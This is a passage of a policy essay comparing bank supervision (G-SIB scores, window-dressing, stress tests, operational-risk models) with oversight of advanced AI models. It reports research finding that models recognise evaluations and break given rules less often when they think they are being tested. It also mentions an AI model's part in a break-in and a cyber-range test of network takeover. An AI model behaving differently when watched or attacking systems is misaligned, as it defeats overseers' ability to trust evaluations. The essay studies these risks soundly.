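Banks know exactly how the score works, because the Committee publishes its cut-offs and totals to show them how to become less important. The 2009 guidance by the IMF, BIS and FSB had warned that too much detail about the criteria would encourage gaming. Most of the indicators are balances at the end of the year, so a bank can look less important by reducing them temporarily when the year ends.

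A bank with 235 points has six too many for the lowest bucket. To lose six points overall, it has to lose 30 in one category, or 90 on one of the three complexity indicators. It could do this by reducing its share of all privately negotiated derivatives from 4% to 3.1%, perhaps by cancelling contracts that offset one another, and it can sign new contracts in January. If its risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, the lower surcharge reduces the capital it has to hold by €4 billion.

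Supervisors call this window-dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the Committee attributed about half of the year-end contractions in its research to the practice. It adds that banks made sizeable adjustments to their derivatives in particular. The other contractions presumably had ordinary causes, such as clients trading less over the holidays. The IIF (2024), a trade association of financial firms, disputed that the evidence was robust. It represents the banks that are subject to the surcharges, but a single bank's accounts do look much the same whether its business fell seasonally or the bank reduced it deliberately.

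Window-dressing can disrupt financial markets as well as understate a bank's score. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation paper, calls the practice unacceptable partly for this reason. If several large banks stop lending against securities in the last week of December, the firms that rely on those loans all have to seek other funding at once, and a rule meant to reduce systemic risk will have slightly increased it.

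In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. With daily averaging, a one-day reduction of 0.9 percentage points would lower the average share of the bank in the example by only 0.0025 points. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on window-dressing on 16 October 2026, fifteen years after the first list, together with a consultation on the whole method. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must currently publish the 13 figures. One possible change is to raise this threshold to €350 billion, which could spare 24 banks, according to Walker (2026). That would reduce paperwork, but outsiders would know less about medium-sized banks.

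### A cap on being irreplaceable

The Committee also had trouble with the substitutability category. Some banks dominate custody, the business of looking after securities for investors, or handle a large share of the world's payments. In 2013 the Committee found that the category was raising these banks' scores more than it had intended, and decided to cap it at 500 points.

An earlier edition of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* illustrates the cap's effect with a hypothetical bank. The bank has 20% of all custody business, 5% of payments and 0.1% of sales of new securities, so its average for substitutability is about 837 points. The cap reduces this to 500, which lowers the bank's total score from 350 to 283 and its surcharge from 2% to 1.5%.

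The cap therefore benefits the banks whose services would be hardest to replace, and a bank already above 500 can take over more of the custody business without adding a point. One argument for the cap is that market share is only a rough proxy for substitutability. A bank with 20% of a service that ten competitors also offer may be easier to replace than one with 5% of a service that nobody else knows how to run. The Committee said it would look for a better measure so that it could remove the cap, but the cap was still in the rules in August 2026.

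### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which had lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. Two days later the American authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk and guaranteed all deposits at both Silicon Valley Bank and the smaller Signature Bank.

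Silicon Valley Bank was far from qualifying for the G-SIB list. It had assets of about $209 billion, or roughly €200 billion. In the Committee's invented example, the sample's exposures total €80 trillion, so a bank of that size would have a 0.25% share and score 25 points for size. Even with the same share in every category, its overall score would be 25, less than a fifth of the 130 points needed to qualify.

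The Committee could fairly reply that its list concerns the world economy, which the failure of one Californian bank would not have brought down. The American authorities were worried mainly about other banks. Many had also bought bonds that had since lost value, or relied on large uninsured deposits, and their customers might have run next. Adrian and Brunnermeier's phrase "systemic as a herd" fits these banks. Scoring banks one at a time cannot identify a herd, however good the indicators are, because the danger comes from what the banks have in common. We can't know whether the run would have spread without the guarantee, so the case shows only that officials thought the bank was systemic when they had to decide over a weekend, not that they were right.

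Credit Suisse was on the list, in the lowest bucket. GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported that the Financial Stability Board had lowered the bank's capital requirement in an earlier revision. At the end of 2022 its core capital was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above the minimum. But after years of scandals and losses, clients had withdrawn more than 100 billion Swiss francs in three months. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its emergency sale to UBS for 3 billion francs.

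The classification was right, since the authorities treated Credit Suisse's failure as a threat to the system. The remedy, extra capital, failed because it absorbs losses but does not give a bank the cash to repay everyone who wants their money back. The score was never meant to show whether Credit Suisse was weak. The sale also made UBS, which is now in the second bucket, more important.

### The AI Act's criteria as indicators

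The AI Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 operations and its count of business users serve a purpose similar to the Committee's 13 figures. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the number of business users is a proxy for how far its effects could reach. An authority can collect both, but neither exactly measures what the law is meant to address.

Compute has an advantage over a bank's derivatives as an indicator, because the total only goes up and a provider cannot reduce it for a day. If the provider does not publish the total, outsiders can only estimate it, so the AI Office needs to get the figure from the provider.

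The larger problem is that the same compute yields more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two, a tenfold drop about every 15 months.

If the Commission wanted its threshold to represent a fixed level of capability, it would have to keep lowering it at that pace. But the Act is concerned with the most advanced models, and these keep improving. As developers spend more on training, models that are no longer remarkable pass 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. However, a developer with efficient methods can reach the frontier with less compute than its rivals, so a higher threshold could exclude its model. For example, a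 frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the present threshold but would be below one of 10^26.

Hacker and colleagues likewise argue that gains in efficiency have undermined the threshold. Compute is still useful for comparing models trained in the same month with similar methods, since a model trained with ten times as much compute will probably be more capable. The comparison is unreliable when the models were trained two years apart or one company's methods are well ahead. A developer with a year's lead at Ho and colleagues' rate could match a rival's 10^25-operation model while staying far below the threshold. A fixed number of operations is therefore a useful indicator of capability for months rather than years. The Act also allows the Commission to use benchmarks, and it will need them more as the threshold ages.

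The count of business users is easier to distort. If a thousand firms reach a model through one software company, the provider may have one registered user or a thousand, depending on who signs up. Users are even harder to count when anyone can download a model's weights, because they can run the model on their own machines without telling the developer, and the number of registered users could be close to zero even if half an industry relies on the model.

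To fill the Act's gap on substitutability, supervisors could borrow the Basel proxy and measure a model's share of a particular service, such as summarising patients' notes for European hospitals. This measure would have the weakness that the custody banks exposed, so it would be better to ask hospitals how long they would need to switch to another model and whether they have ever tried. The Act's criteria also leave out links between models, such as shared training data, and the Basel indicators have much the same gap.

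Calculating shares also requires knowing the totals. The Basel Committee can add up the figures because national supervisors require every bank in the sample to report them in the same form. For AI, only the AI Office could ask competing providers for their figures, and it would still have to estimate the use of downloadable models.

### Two models and two rankings

Suppose all general-purpose models together have used 5 × 10^26 operations of training compute and have 200,000 business users. One company trains model A with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it to 200 research firms. Another company trains model B with 5 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as much. Model B has 40,000 business users, the most of any model.

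Under the AI Act, model A is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and B is not. The number of B's users counts in favour of designating it, but the Commission would have to take the decision. A score in the Basel style could use four equally weighted categories, two of which require figures that nobody currently collects:

| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10% = 1,000 points | 1% = 100 points |
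| Business users | 0.1% = 10 points | 20% = 2,000 points |
| Customers with no tested replacement | 0% = 0 points | 15% = 1,500 points |
| Connections to other AI systems | 0.1% = 10 points | 10% = 1,000 points |
| Average | 255 points | 1,150 points |

Model B now scores more than four times as high as A, largely because of the choice of categories, three of which concern how people use the model. For A to come first, compute would need about 62% of the weight, with the other three categories sharing the rest equally. The Basel Committee's choice of equal weights is a similar judgement.

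Multiplying the figures gives a different margin. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which also proposes a "systemically important AI institution" tier modelled on the G-SIB list, multiplies a model's compute by its autonomy and its reach, with autonomy and reach each scored from 0 to 1. If the two models are equally autonomous and we measure reach by business users, B has a reach of 1 and A of 0.005, so B scores 20 times as high as A. A very capable model that nobody outside the laboratory can use would score almost zero. To prevent this, Mehta sets a small minimum reach for any model above a certain capability. In this example, the minimum would have to be 0.1 for A to score as high as B.

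The case for ranking A first is that some harms need only one user. If A can help a novice make a pathogen, having 200 customers instead of 40,000 makes little difference, and a thief who copied the model could give it to anyone. If the company released A to the public, its reach could also change within a day, long before the next annual score. Even a model with no customers can cause harm, as the internal OpenAI model did when it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

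B could be ranked first because a fault in it would reach 40,000 businesses at once, many of which have no substitute. Hacker and colleagues object to the compute threshold for the same reason. They say it may overlook smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure while catching large models that few people use.

Both arguments are sound, but a single score cannot reflect both. The Basel Committee can average its five categories because they all describe the consequences of one event, the failure of the bank. The concern with A is misuse or loss of control, while the concern with B is a shared fault or an outage, and a low score for one risk does not offset a high score for the other. A supervisor would do better to keep two lists, one ranked by capability and the other by dependence, and closely examine any model near the top of either.

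## Stress tests: simulating a crisis before it happens

A score can rank banks by the damage their failure would do, but it cannot show how a particular crisis would unfold. Supervisors estimate that with stress tests, in which they invent a deep recession or a market crash and calculate the effect on each bank. The tests worked best in 2009, during a crisis, when the American government had money ready for any bank that fell short. In calm years they have given little warning, and most of them treat each bank in isolation. Evaluations of AI models usually treat each model in isolation too, and they measure what it can do, not the harm that would follow.

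### From a recession to a capital requirement

The bank in the earlier example has €100 million of loans and €8 million of capital. Suppose that €60 million of the loans are mortgages and €40 million are loans to businesses. The supervisor begins with a scenario, such as unemployment doubling and house prices falling by a quarter.

A loss model then translates the recession into bad loans. For each type of loan,

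loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of the defaulted money that the bank never recovers

Economists use what borrowers did in earlier downturns to estimate what share of loans will default and what share of the money owed on those loans the bank will lose. If 10% of the mortgages default and the bank loses 30% of the money owed on them, the loss is €1.8 million. If 20% of the business loans default and the bank loses half of the money owed on them, the loss is €4 million.

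The supervisor spreads the total of €5.8 million over the three years of the scenario, adds the profit that the bank would still make on its other loans, and follows its capital from year to year:

| | Losses | Profit before losses | Capital at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | €8.0 million |
| Year 1 | €2.4 million | €0.6 million | €6.2 million |
| Year 2 | €3.0 million | €0.6 million | €3.8 million |
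| Year 3 | €0.4 million | €0.6 million | €4.0 million |

The lowest point decides the result, because depositors could run before the bank recovers. If the supervisor wants capital of at least 5% of loans throughout, the bank is €1.2 million short in the second year. It would have to sell new shares, or stop paying dividends until it had made up the difference. In the United States, the fall in the capital ratio, here 4.2 percentage points, feeds directly into the bank's capital requirement. The Bank of England and the ECB use the result as one input to a judgement.

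The bank could also pass by cutting its lending by €24 million, since capital of €3.8 million is 5% of €76 million. Supervisors want to avoid this because of Crockett's warning about what happens when every bank cuts lending in a recession. So they usually assume that banks keep lending, and in 2009 the American authorities told banks how many dollars of new capital to raise instead of setting a higher ratio.

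### Public money behind the test

In early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 biggest against a scenario in which unemployment averaged 10.3% the following year. They estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, and in May they published the results for each bank. Ten banks fell short by a combined $74.6 billion, and nine of them raised their share without new public money.

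The regulators could be strict because public money was available to banks that fell short. Judge explains in a case study for Microsoft, part of *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, that Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Without such money, a regulator who announces that a bank is short of capital may start a run on it. Regulators are therefore reluctant to hold a public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the consequences.

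The test probably contributed to the recovery, but it is hard to say how much. American share prices had started to rise in March, two months before the results, and the Federal Reserve was already lending on a huge scale.

European supervisors tried to repeat the success with much less backing. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks, and only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue of €85 billion, mainly because of its banks. The supervisors had counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading, although the banks planned to keep most of their bonds until repayment. They had in effect assumed that no European government would default, at a time when investors feared a default.

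In July 2011 the new European Banking Authority tested 90 banks and failed eight. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily, with core capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of the scenario. By October it had collapsed, and Belgium bought its Belgian business for €4 billion. Dexia had paid for long-term bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing the loans. The test measured capital, so it could not detect a shortage of cash.

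Ireland's own test of March 2011 was more convincing. The central bank brought in outside consultants to examine the banks' loans, and concluded that four banks needed another €24 billion. By then Ireland had the rescue money to fill the gap.

### Why tests in calm times miss crises

Central banks and the IMF had run stress tests for years before the financial crisis that began in 2007. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), BIS economists Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis wrote that they knew of none that had identified the vulnerabilities in advance. They concluded that such tests help manage a crisis that has begun, but are poor at giving early warning of one. A test run in good times can even do harm by reassuring people who should be worried.

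One reason is that, as Crockett complained, a boom makes everything look safe. The loss model's default rates come from recent years, when few borrowers defaulted. If the supervisor in the example had expected 8% of business loans to default instead of 20%, the predicted loss on them would have been €1.6 million instead of €4 million. The bank would have finished the scenario with €6.4 million and passed easily.

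The scenario also tends to be too mild. After a long boom, a supervisor who proposes a one-third fall in house prices has to persuade colleagues and bankers that it is plausible, when recent data suggest otherwise. In 2009 nobody needed persuading because the recession was already under way.

Borio and colleagues' last criticism is that the models assumed a shock twice as large does about twice the damage, and mostly ignored how banks make things worse for each other. In a real crisis, the damage can be far out of proportion to its cause. The forced sales that started with a loss of €2 million would hardly have appeared in such a model.

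More severe scenarios would help only if they tested for the right risk. In the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2023, interest rates fell, as they do in most recessions. A month after the Fed published it, rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank. A supervisor could test several scenarios each year, but that is expensive, and there are far more possible crises than anyone can model.

### When banks can see the questions

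Banks that know what is in a test can prepare for it without becoming safer. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the American tests of 2013 and 2014 and found that banks' projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore have guessed its result from the previous one. Cornett and colleagues (2020) found signs that banks took advantage of this predictability. In the quarter on which the Federal Reserve based its test, the tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did, and the difference reversed soon afterwards. This resembles the window-dressing of G-SIB scores, but here the comparison with untested banks makes a seasonal explanation less likely.

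For years the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models secret for this reason. It also feared what it called a "model monoculture", in which banks copied the official model and neglected their own. Banks would then tend to buy whatever assets the official model treated as safe, and any mistake in it would expose them all.

The banks also complained, reasonably, that the model determined how much capital they had to hold, yet they could neither check it nor challenge its errors. At the end of 2024 several of their trade associations sued. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full and to invite comments on each year's scenarios before using them. Michael Barr, a member of its board, argued against the plan because it would make the test weaker and easier to game. In February 2026 the board decided to leave capital requirements from earlier tests unchanged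 until 2027, so that it could first revise the models in response to comments.

In an older American test, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote its model into a public rule. Both companies met the resulting capital requirement until shortly before the government took them over. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force, and that the test simulated too small a fall in house prices. Publication alone didn't cause this failure, since a regulator can revise a published model, but it is likely to do so less often if every change needs a public consultation.

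### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, the supervisor names a result, such as the loss of half a bank's capital, and the bank looks for events that could cause it. In the example above, a loss of €4 million could come from defaults on business loans, a fraud, or a fall in the value of bonds. For 2026, the ECB asked the banks it supervises to find geopolitical events that would lower their capital ratio by three percentage points.

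This makes it harder to overlook a danger because nobody put it in the scenario. A bank whose depositors are all technology companies would have to consider what happens if they all withdraw their money at the same time. The method is less useful for setting capital, because it lists ways the bank could fail without showing how likely they are. The bank also runs the search itself, and may not look hard for answers that would embarrass it.

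Testers of AI models already do something similar when they name a harmful result, such as working instructions for a weapon, and search for any prompt that produces it. They seldom start from a result outside the model. In a reverse test for the thousand hospitals that share a model, testers might ask what could stop treatment at a hundred of them on the same day. The answers could include an error in the model, but also an expired contract, a cyberattack on the provider, or an update that every hospital installed overnight.

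### Letting firms react to one another

Suppose an investment fund needs £5 million in a crisis and plans to borrow it from its bank, while the bank plans to stop lending to funds. Each plan looks workable on its own. Only someone who sees both will notice that the fund will have to sell its bonds instead, and that many other funds will be selling at the same time.

The Bank of England built its system-wide exploratory scenario to find such conflicts. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms the same ten-day market shock and asked what each would do. It then worked out the combined effect and ran a second round so that the firms could react to each other's responses. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make.

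When the Bank of England published the results in November 2024, it warned that the market in sterling corporate bonds could suffer "a jump to illiquidity" (Robinson, *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook*), meaning that sellers might suddenly find no buyers. Nobody had to raise capital as a result. The consequences were for market rules, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes changes it is exploring to loans secured on British government bonds. Lenders in this market often demand no safety margin, so even a small fall in the price of the bonds leaves them with too little security.

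A second exercise is under way on private markets, such as loans made by investment funds. Its scenario combines a global supply shock with a deep recession. Forty-six firms agreed to take part, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), and the final report is due in 2027.

These exercises address the interactions that Borio and colleagues found missing, but they rely on firms reporting what they think they would do. In a panic, firms might do something else. Each exercise takes more than a year, and the Bank of England has only run one scenario at a time. The Bank can also include only firms that agree to join or that it can compel.

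### How model evaluations compare

The model evaluations that Article 55 requires differ in several ways from both kinds of stress test:

| | Test of individual banks | System-wide exercise | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scenario | The supervisor, usually with one for all banks | The central bank, with one shock for all firms | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside evaluator |
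| What they measure | Capital at its lowest point | Firms' reactions and the effect on markets | What the model can do or tends to do |
| What a bad result leads to | More capital or lower dividends | Changes to market rules | More safeguards or a delayed release |
| Interactions | Mostly missing | The main purpose | Mostly missing, apart from some tests with several agents |

A supervisor knows less about any one bank than the bank does, but it can compare banks because the stress test puts them all through the same simulated recession on the same date. AI providers mostly choose their own tests, so the AI Office may receive two reports that it cannot compare. The AI Act allows the Office to evaluate models itself, particularly to investigate systemic risks. It could give competing models the same test and see which ones fail on the same questions.

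The bank test also has a common unit, because losses, capital and the remedy are all in euros. A shortfall of €1.2 million calls for €1.2 million in extra capital. An AI evaluator who finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen has no similar way to calculate the remedy from the result.

A recent hacking test illustrates the gap between a model's score and the damage to society. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had two OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), says that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. But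 the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

This is strong evidence about what the models can do, and the institute believes it supports OpenAI's rating of both as "Critical" for cyber risk. At that price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000. But to estimate the loss, we would also need to know how many attackers can use such a model without safeguards, how many companies have the same weakness, how quickly defenders would notice, and who depends on the services that stop. The loss might be a day's work at one company or a country's payment system for a week. Knowing only what the models can do is like knowing, in the bank example, that a borrower can default without knowing how much the bank has lent or how much capital it has.

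A version of the system-wide exercise could estimate the rest. Suppose an authority tells the thousand hospitals that their model will be unavailable for two weeks, and each replies that it would switch to the same second provider. If that provider has room for only 300, the other 700 plans fail, even though every hospital would have passed an individual test. In a second round, the hospitals could explain what they would do instead. The AI Office could ask the second provider about its capacity, but it does not directly supervise hospitals, so health authorities would have to take part.

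### Models that recognise a test

Banks adapt to a test in the months before it, but an AI model can adapt during the test if it notices that the situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best models, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

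Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules they had been given. The models did so less often when they classified the situation as a test than when they did not. Good behaviour during an evaluation may therefore be unrepresentative of the model's usual behaviour, just as a bank's accounts on 31 December may look better than its position during the rest of the year.

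The comparison with banks is imperfect, because a bank's managers game a test deliberately, whereas a provider may not know that its model behaves differently when tested. Providers can also game evaluations themselves, by training a model on tasks similar to those in a published test.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on the result. A model cannot fake taking over a network, so the hacking test gives a reliable minimum estimate of what the two models can do. But a model that fails such a test might be hiding its ability, and one that behaves well in an honesty test might be doing so because it is being tested. Bank supervisors respond to gaming by varying their scenarios and collecting averages instead of year-end figures. AI testers could similarly vary their tests and check them against records of real use, which the model's provider or its customers would have to supply.

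Judge also points out that banks run their own stress tests, which give supervisors a separate view of how well each bank manages its risks. The AI Office could use providers' own evaluations in the same way. If a provider finds uncomfortable results and acts on them, that is some evidence that it manages risk well, whatever score its model received.

Her account of 2009 implies that a regulator who discovered a dangerous fault in an AI model on which thousands of hospitals depend would need a way to limit the damage. Without one, the regulator would hesitate to publish the result or withdraw the model. Money would not be enough, because the hospitals would need a tested replacement they could use the next day. No supervisor has such a replacement to serve as the equivalent of the Treasury's $700 billion.

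### Stress tests for AI in finance

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons accused the authorities of a wait-and-see approach and called for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with a market shock caused by AI. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had told the committee that such a test would be valuable. One fear is that AI systems trading in the same market would all sell in response to bad news.

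Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting, agreed that stress tests were valuable, and described work on economic scenarios, cyber and operational tests, and simulations of trading by AI agents.

The operational tests have advanced furthest. The Bank of England will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and service failures, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will assess how individual firms and the wider sector respond and restore services. Financial authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their response to several AI incidents at once. In October, an industry group rehearsed for the disruption of a global cloud provider.

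These plans could supply part of what the hacking test lacks. The AI Security Institute can establish what a model could do to a network, and the Bank of England can then examine what would happen to payments if such an attack succeeded. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advanced models help attackers exploit weaknesses that many firms and suppliers share, so several could fail together. From March 2027, financial firms will have to report which outside suppliers they depend on. The Bank of England could then base a scenario on suppliers that firms actually share.

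The economic scenarios are less developed. The exercise on private markets already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to the technology's development. This tests the danger of AI as an investment, which is real. The committee notes that AI shares fell sharply after the American elections in November 2026 and that hedge funds made the fall worse by selling. But the exercise does not test what happens when AI does the trading. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that a system-wide exercise on turmoil caused by AI was still only one option under discussion in October.

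The Bank of England has some reason to wait, because a market test might find little today. The Bank judges that financial firms so far make little use of autonomous agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from the Bank's October survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

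However, the Bank of England itself said in April that the risks could increase rapidly. It published the scenario for its private-markets exercise in June 2026 and expects to finish the exercise in 2027. If it starts preparing a test of AI trading only when agents are common, the results could arrive a year or more after the danger. It could start with a small exercise for the firms that use agents most and add others later.

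Another proposal is to test the models themselves once for the whole financial industry, because each bank now has to examine the same few models separately. The Global Treasurer reports that Harriet Rees, an executive at Starling Bank and a government adviser on AI in finance, suggested such a regime, with the AI Security Institute as the favourite to run it. A good shared test could find a fault before it reached every bank, but banks might stop doing their own checks, leaving them all exposed to any fault the test missed. The test also would not show how the banks' agents would affect one another, which the Financial Policy Committee now treats as a danger even when each agent does what its owner intended.

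Research on that last problem has begun. BIS (2026) announced Project Logos in June, together with the Bank of England and the German central bank. The researchers put agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Their aims include comparing these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, finding out what makes them act alike, and examining whether they amplify a shock under stress and uncertainty. The results could help test Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture that agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad.

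Such a simulation lets researchers run the agents themselves through the same crash a thousand times, changing one condition at a time, whereas managers in the 2024 exercise could only describe what they would do. But an agent that recognises the market as a simulation may not trade as it would with a client's money, so the researchers will need to compare its behaviour with records from real accounts.

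## Loss records and expert estimates of rare events

A hacking test can show that a model is able to take over a network, but the provider still has to estimate how likely the resulting harm is. Banks have had the same problem with fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. From 2006, international rules let them use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover a loss so large that they would exceed it only once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee gave up on those models in 2017 because the results were unreliable. Estimates of AI risk have to rely even more on expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely.

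### A thousand years from fifteen

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a trader who hides losses, a computer breakdown and a fine for rigging an interest rate. It is the bank risk most similar to harm from AI, because it comes from how an organisation works, and the organisation cannot remove it by selling an asset. The possible losses also have no obvious upper limit. A lender can lose no more than it lent, but nobody knows in advance what one lawsuit could cost. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, put the penalties that American regulators imposed on financial firms at $31.3 billion in 2012 and $43.4 billion in 2013.

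The simplest Basel rule required a bank to hold capital for operational risk equal to 15% of its average gross income. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which American regulators made compulsory for large banks, each bank built its own model, which had to use four kinds of information: the bank's own past losses, other banks' losses, scenarios in which experts imagined losses that had not happened yet, and an assessment of the bank's internal controls.

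Most banks combined the frequency and size of losses in a simulation. Suppose a bank suffers two large frauds a year on average. The computer draws a number of frauds for one imaginary year, which is zero about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. It then draws a size for each fraud and adds up the sizes. After a million imaginary years, the bank needs enough capital to cover the thousandth-worst total.

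Many banks had only 10 or 15 years of records, so they filled in the rest of the thousand years with an assumption about how large losses can get. A common choice was the lognormal distribution, in which a parameter called sigma sets how much larger the worst losses are than typical ones. Suppose half the frauds in the example cost more than €100,000. At two frauds a year, there would be 2,000 in a thousand years. One fraud in 2,000 costs more than €72 million if sigma is 2, and more than €374 million if sigma is 2.5.

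Real loss records often cannot show which estimate is right. Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to one American bank's data and found that capital requirements of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion matched the record almost equally well. Statisticians often stabilize such a model by discarding the most extreme observations, but here those are the most informative ones. Two of the three authors worked for Oliver Wyman, a consultancy with bank clients, and they wanted looser rules, but their complaint about unstable results was common. Cameron's *Ridiculous, flawed, too diverse* reported critics' claims that different models could produce capital figures billions of dollars apart from the same losses.

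Pooling data helped with the shortage but made irrelevant losses hard to exclude. By 2015 an industry group called ORX had collected about 350,000 losses from 65 firms, with the names and descriptions removed. Other banks' fines for rigging LIBOR, an interest rate, could raise the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped to set it. That bank could not easily argue that the fines were irrelevant, because it could not tell which entries they were.

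Expert scenarios could in principle have filled the gap. Federal Reserve guidance allowed a bank with little data of its own to give them more weight. But supervisors feared that banks would imagine only mild disasters. Ames and colleagues report that banks widely believed American regulators would accept scenarios only when they increased capital. A bank that improved its controls therefore got little reduction in its capital requirement, while a record loss anywhere in the industry could raise it.

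### Why the Basel Committee gave up

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) because banks' internal models were complex and so different that nobody could compare their results. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) sets out the final decision and adds that some banks had lost more than their capital requirement for operational risk, and that internal models are bad at predicting fines for misconduct.

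The Committee also pointed out that a bank has an incentive to understate its risks when its own model sets its capital. The best evidence for this comes from lending, where Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found in records of individual German loans that banks systematically underreported risk under model-based rules, particularly the banks with most to gain. Banks had at least as much room to understate operational risk, since a modest change in sigma could save a bank hundreds of millions and no supervisor could prove the change wrong.

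The replacement formula multiplies a measure of the bank's income by a factor based on its losses over the previous ten years. Banks can no longer choose a convenient distribution, but Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the draft version and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. Its results also generally varied more between banks than those of models fitted to the loss data. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) also found the draft unstable. The final formula is similar. Because it relies on past data, a bank that starts a dangerous line of business has to hold little extra capital until the losses occur.

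In March 2026, American regulators replaced their 2023 plan for the new capital rules, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would let some foreign banks avoid the operational-risk charge, according to Clancy's *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* (2026). ORX (2024) says many banks are keen to adapt their old operational-risk models for day-to-day risk management, where a low estimate no longer lowers the bank's capital requirement.

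### What quiet years can prove

A long period without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a disaster has the same unknown probability p every year, and one year does not affect the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so the highest value we cannot rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

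| Years without a disaster | Highest annual probability we cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures are upper limits. After three years without such a loss, the true probability could still be one in a million, but the record alone is no reason to think so. A bank would need about three thousand years of records to confirm directly that a loss happens no more than once in a thousand years. The 65 firms in ORX could together collect that much data in 46 years if they were all alike and their disasters were independent.

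Independence matters even more for AI. Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same model for three years and none has a disaster. For mistakes that strike each hospital separately, that is 3,000 years of experience, and the upper limit is 0.1% a year. But a fault in the model itself would hit all thousand hospitals in the same week, so for such faults they have only three years of experience in total, and the limit is 63% a year. Even three years overstates the evidence, because the provider has probably replaced the model at least once in that time. Adding customers therefore quickly produces evidence about ordinary errors but almost none about the shared ones that a bank supervisor would call systemic.

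### Asking the experts

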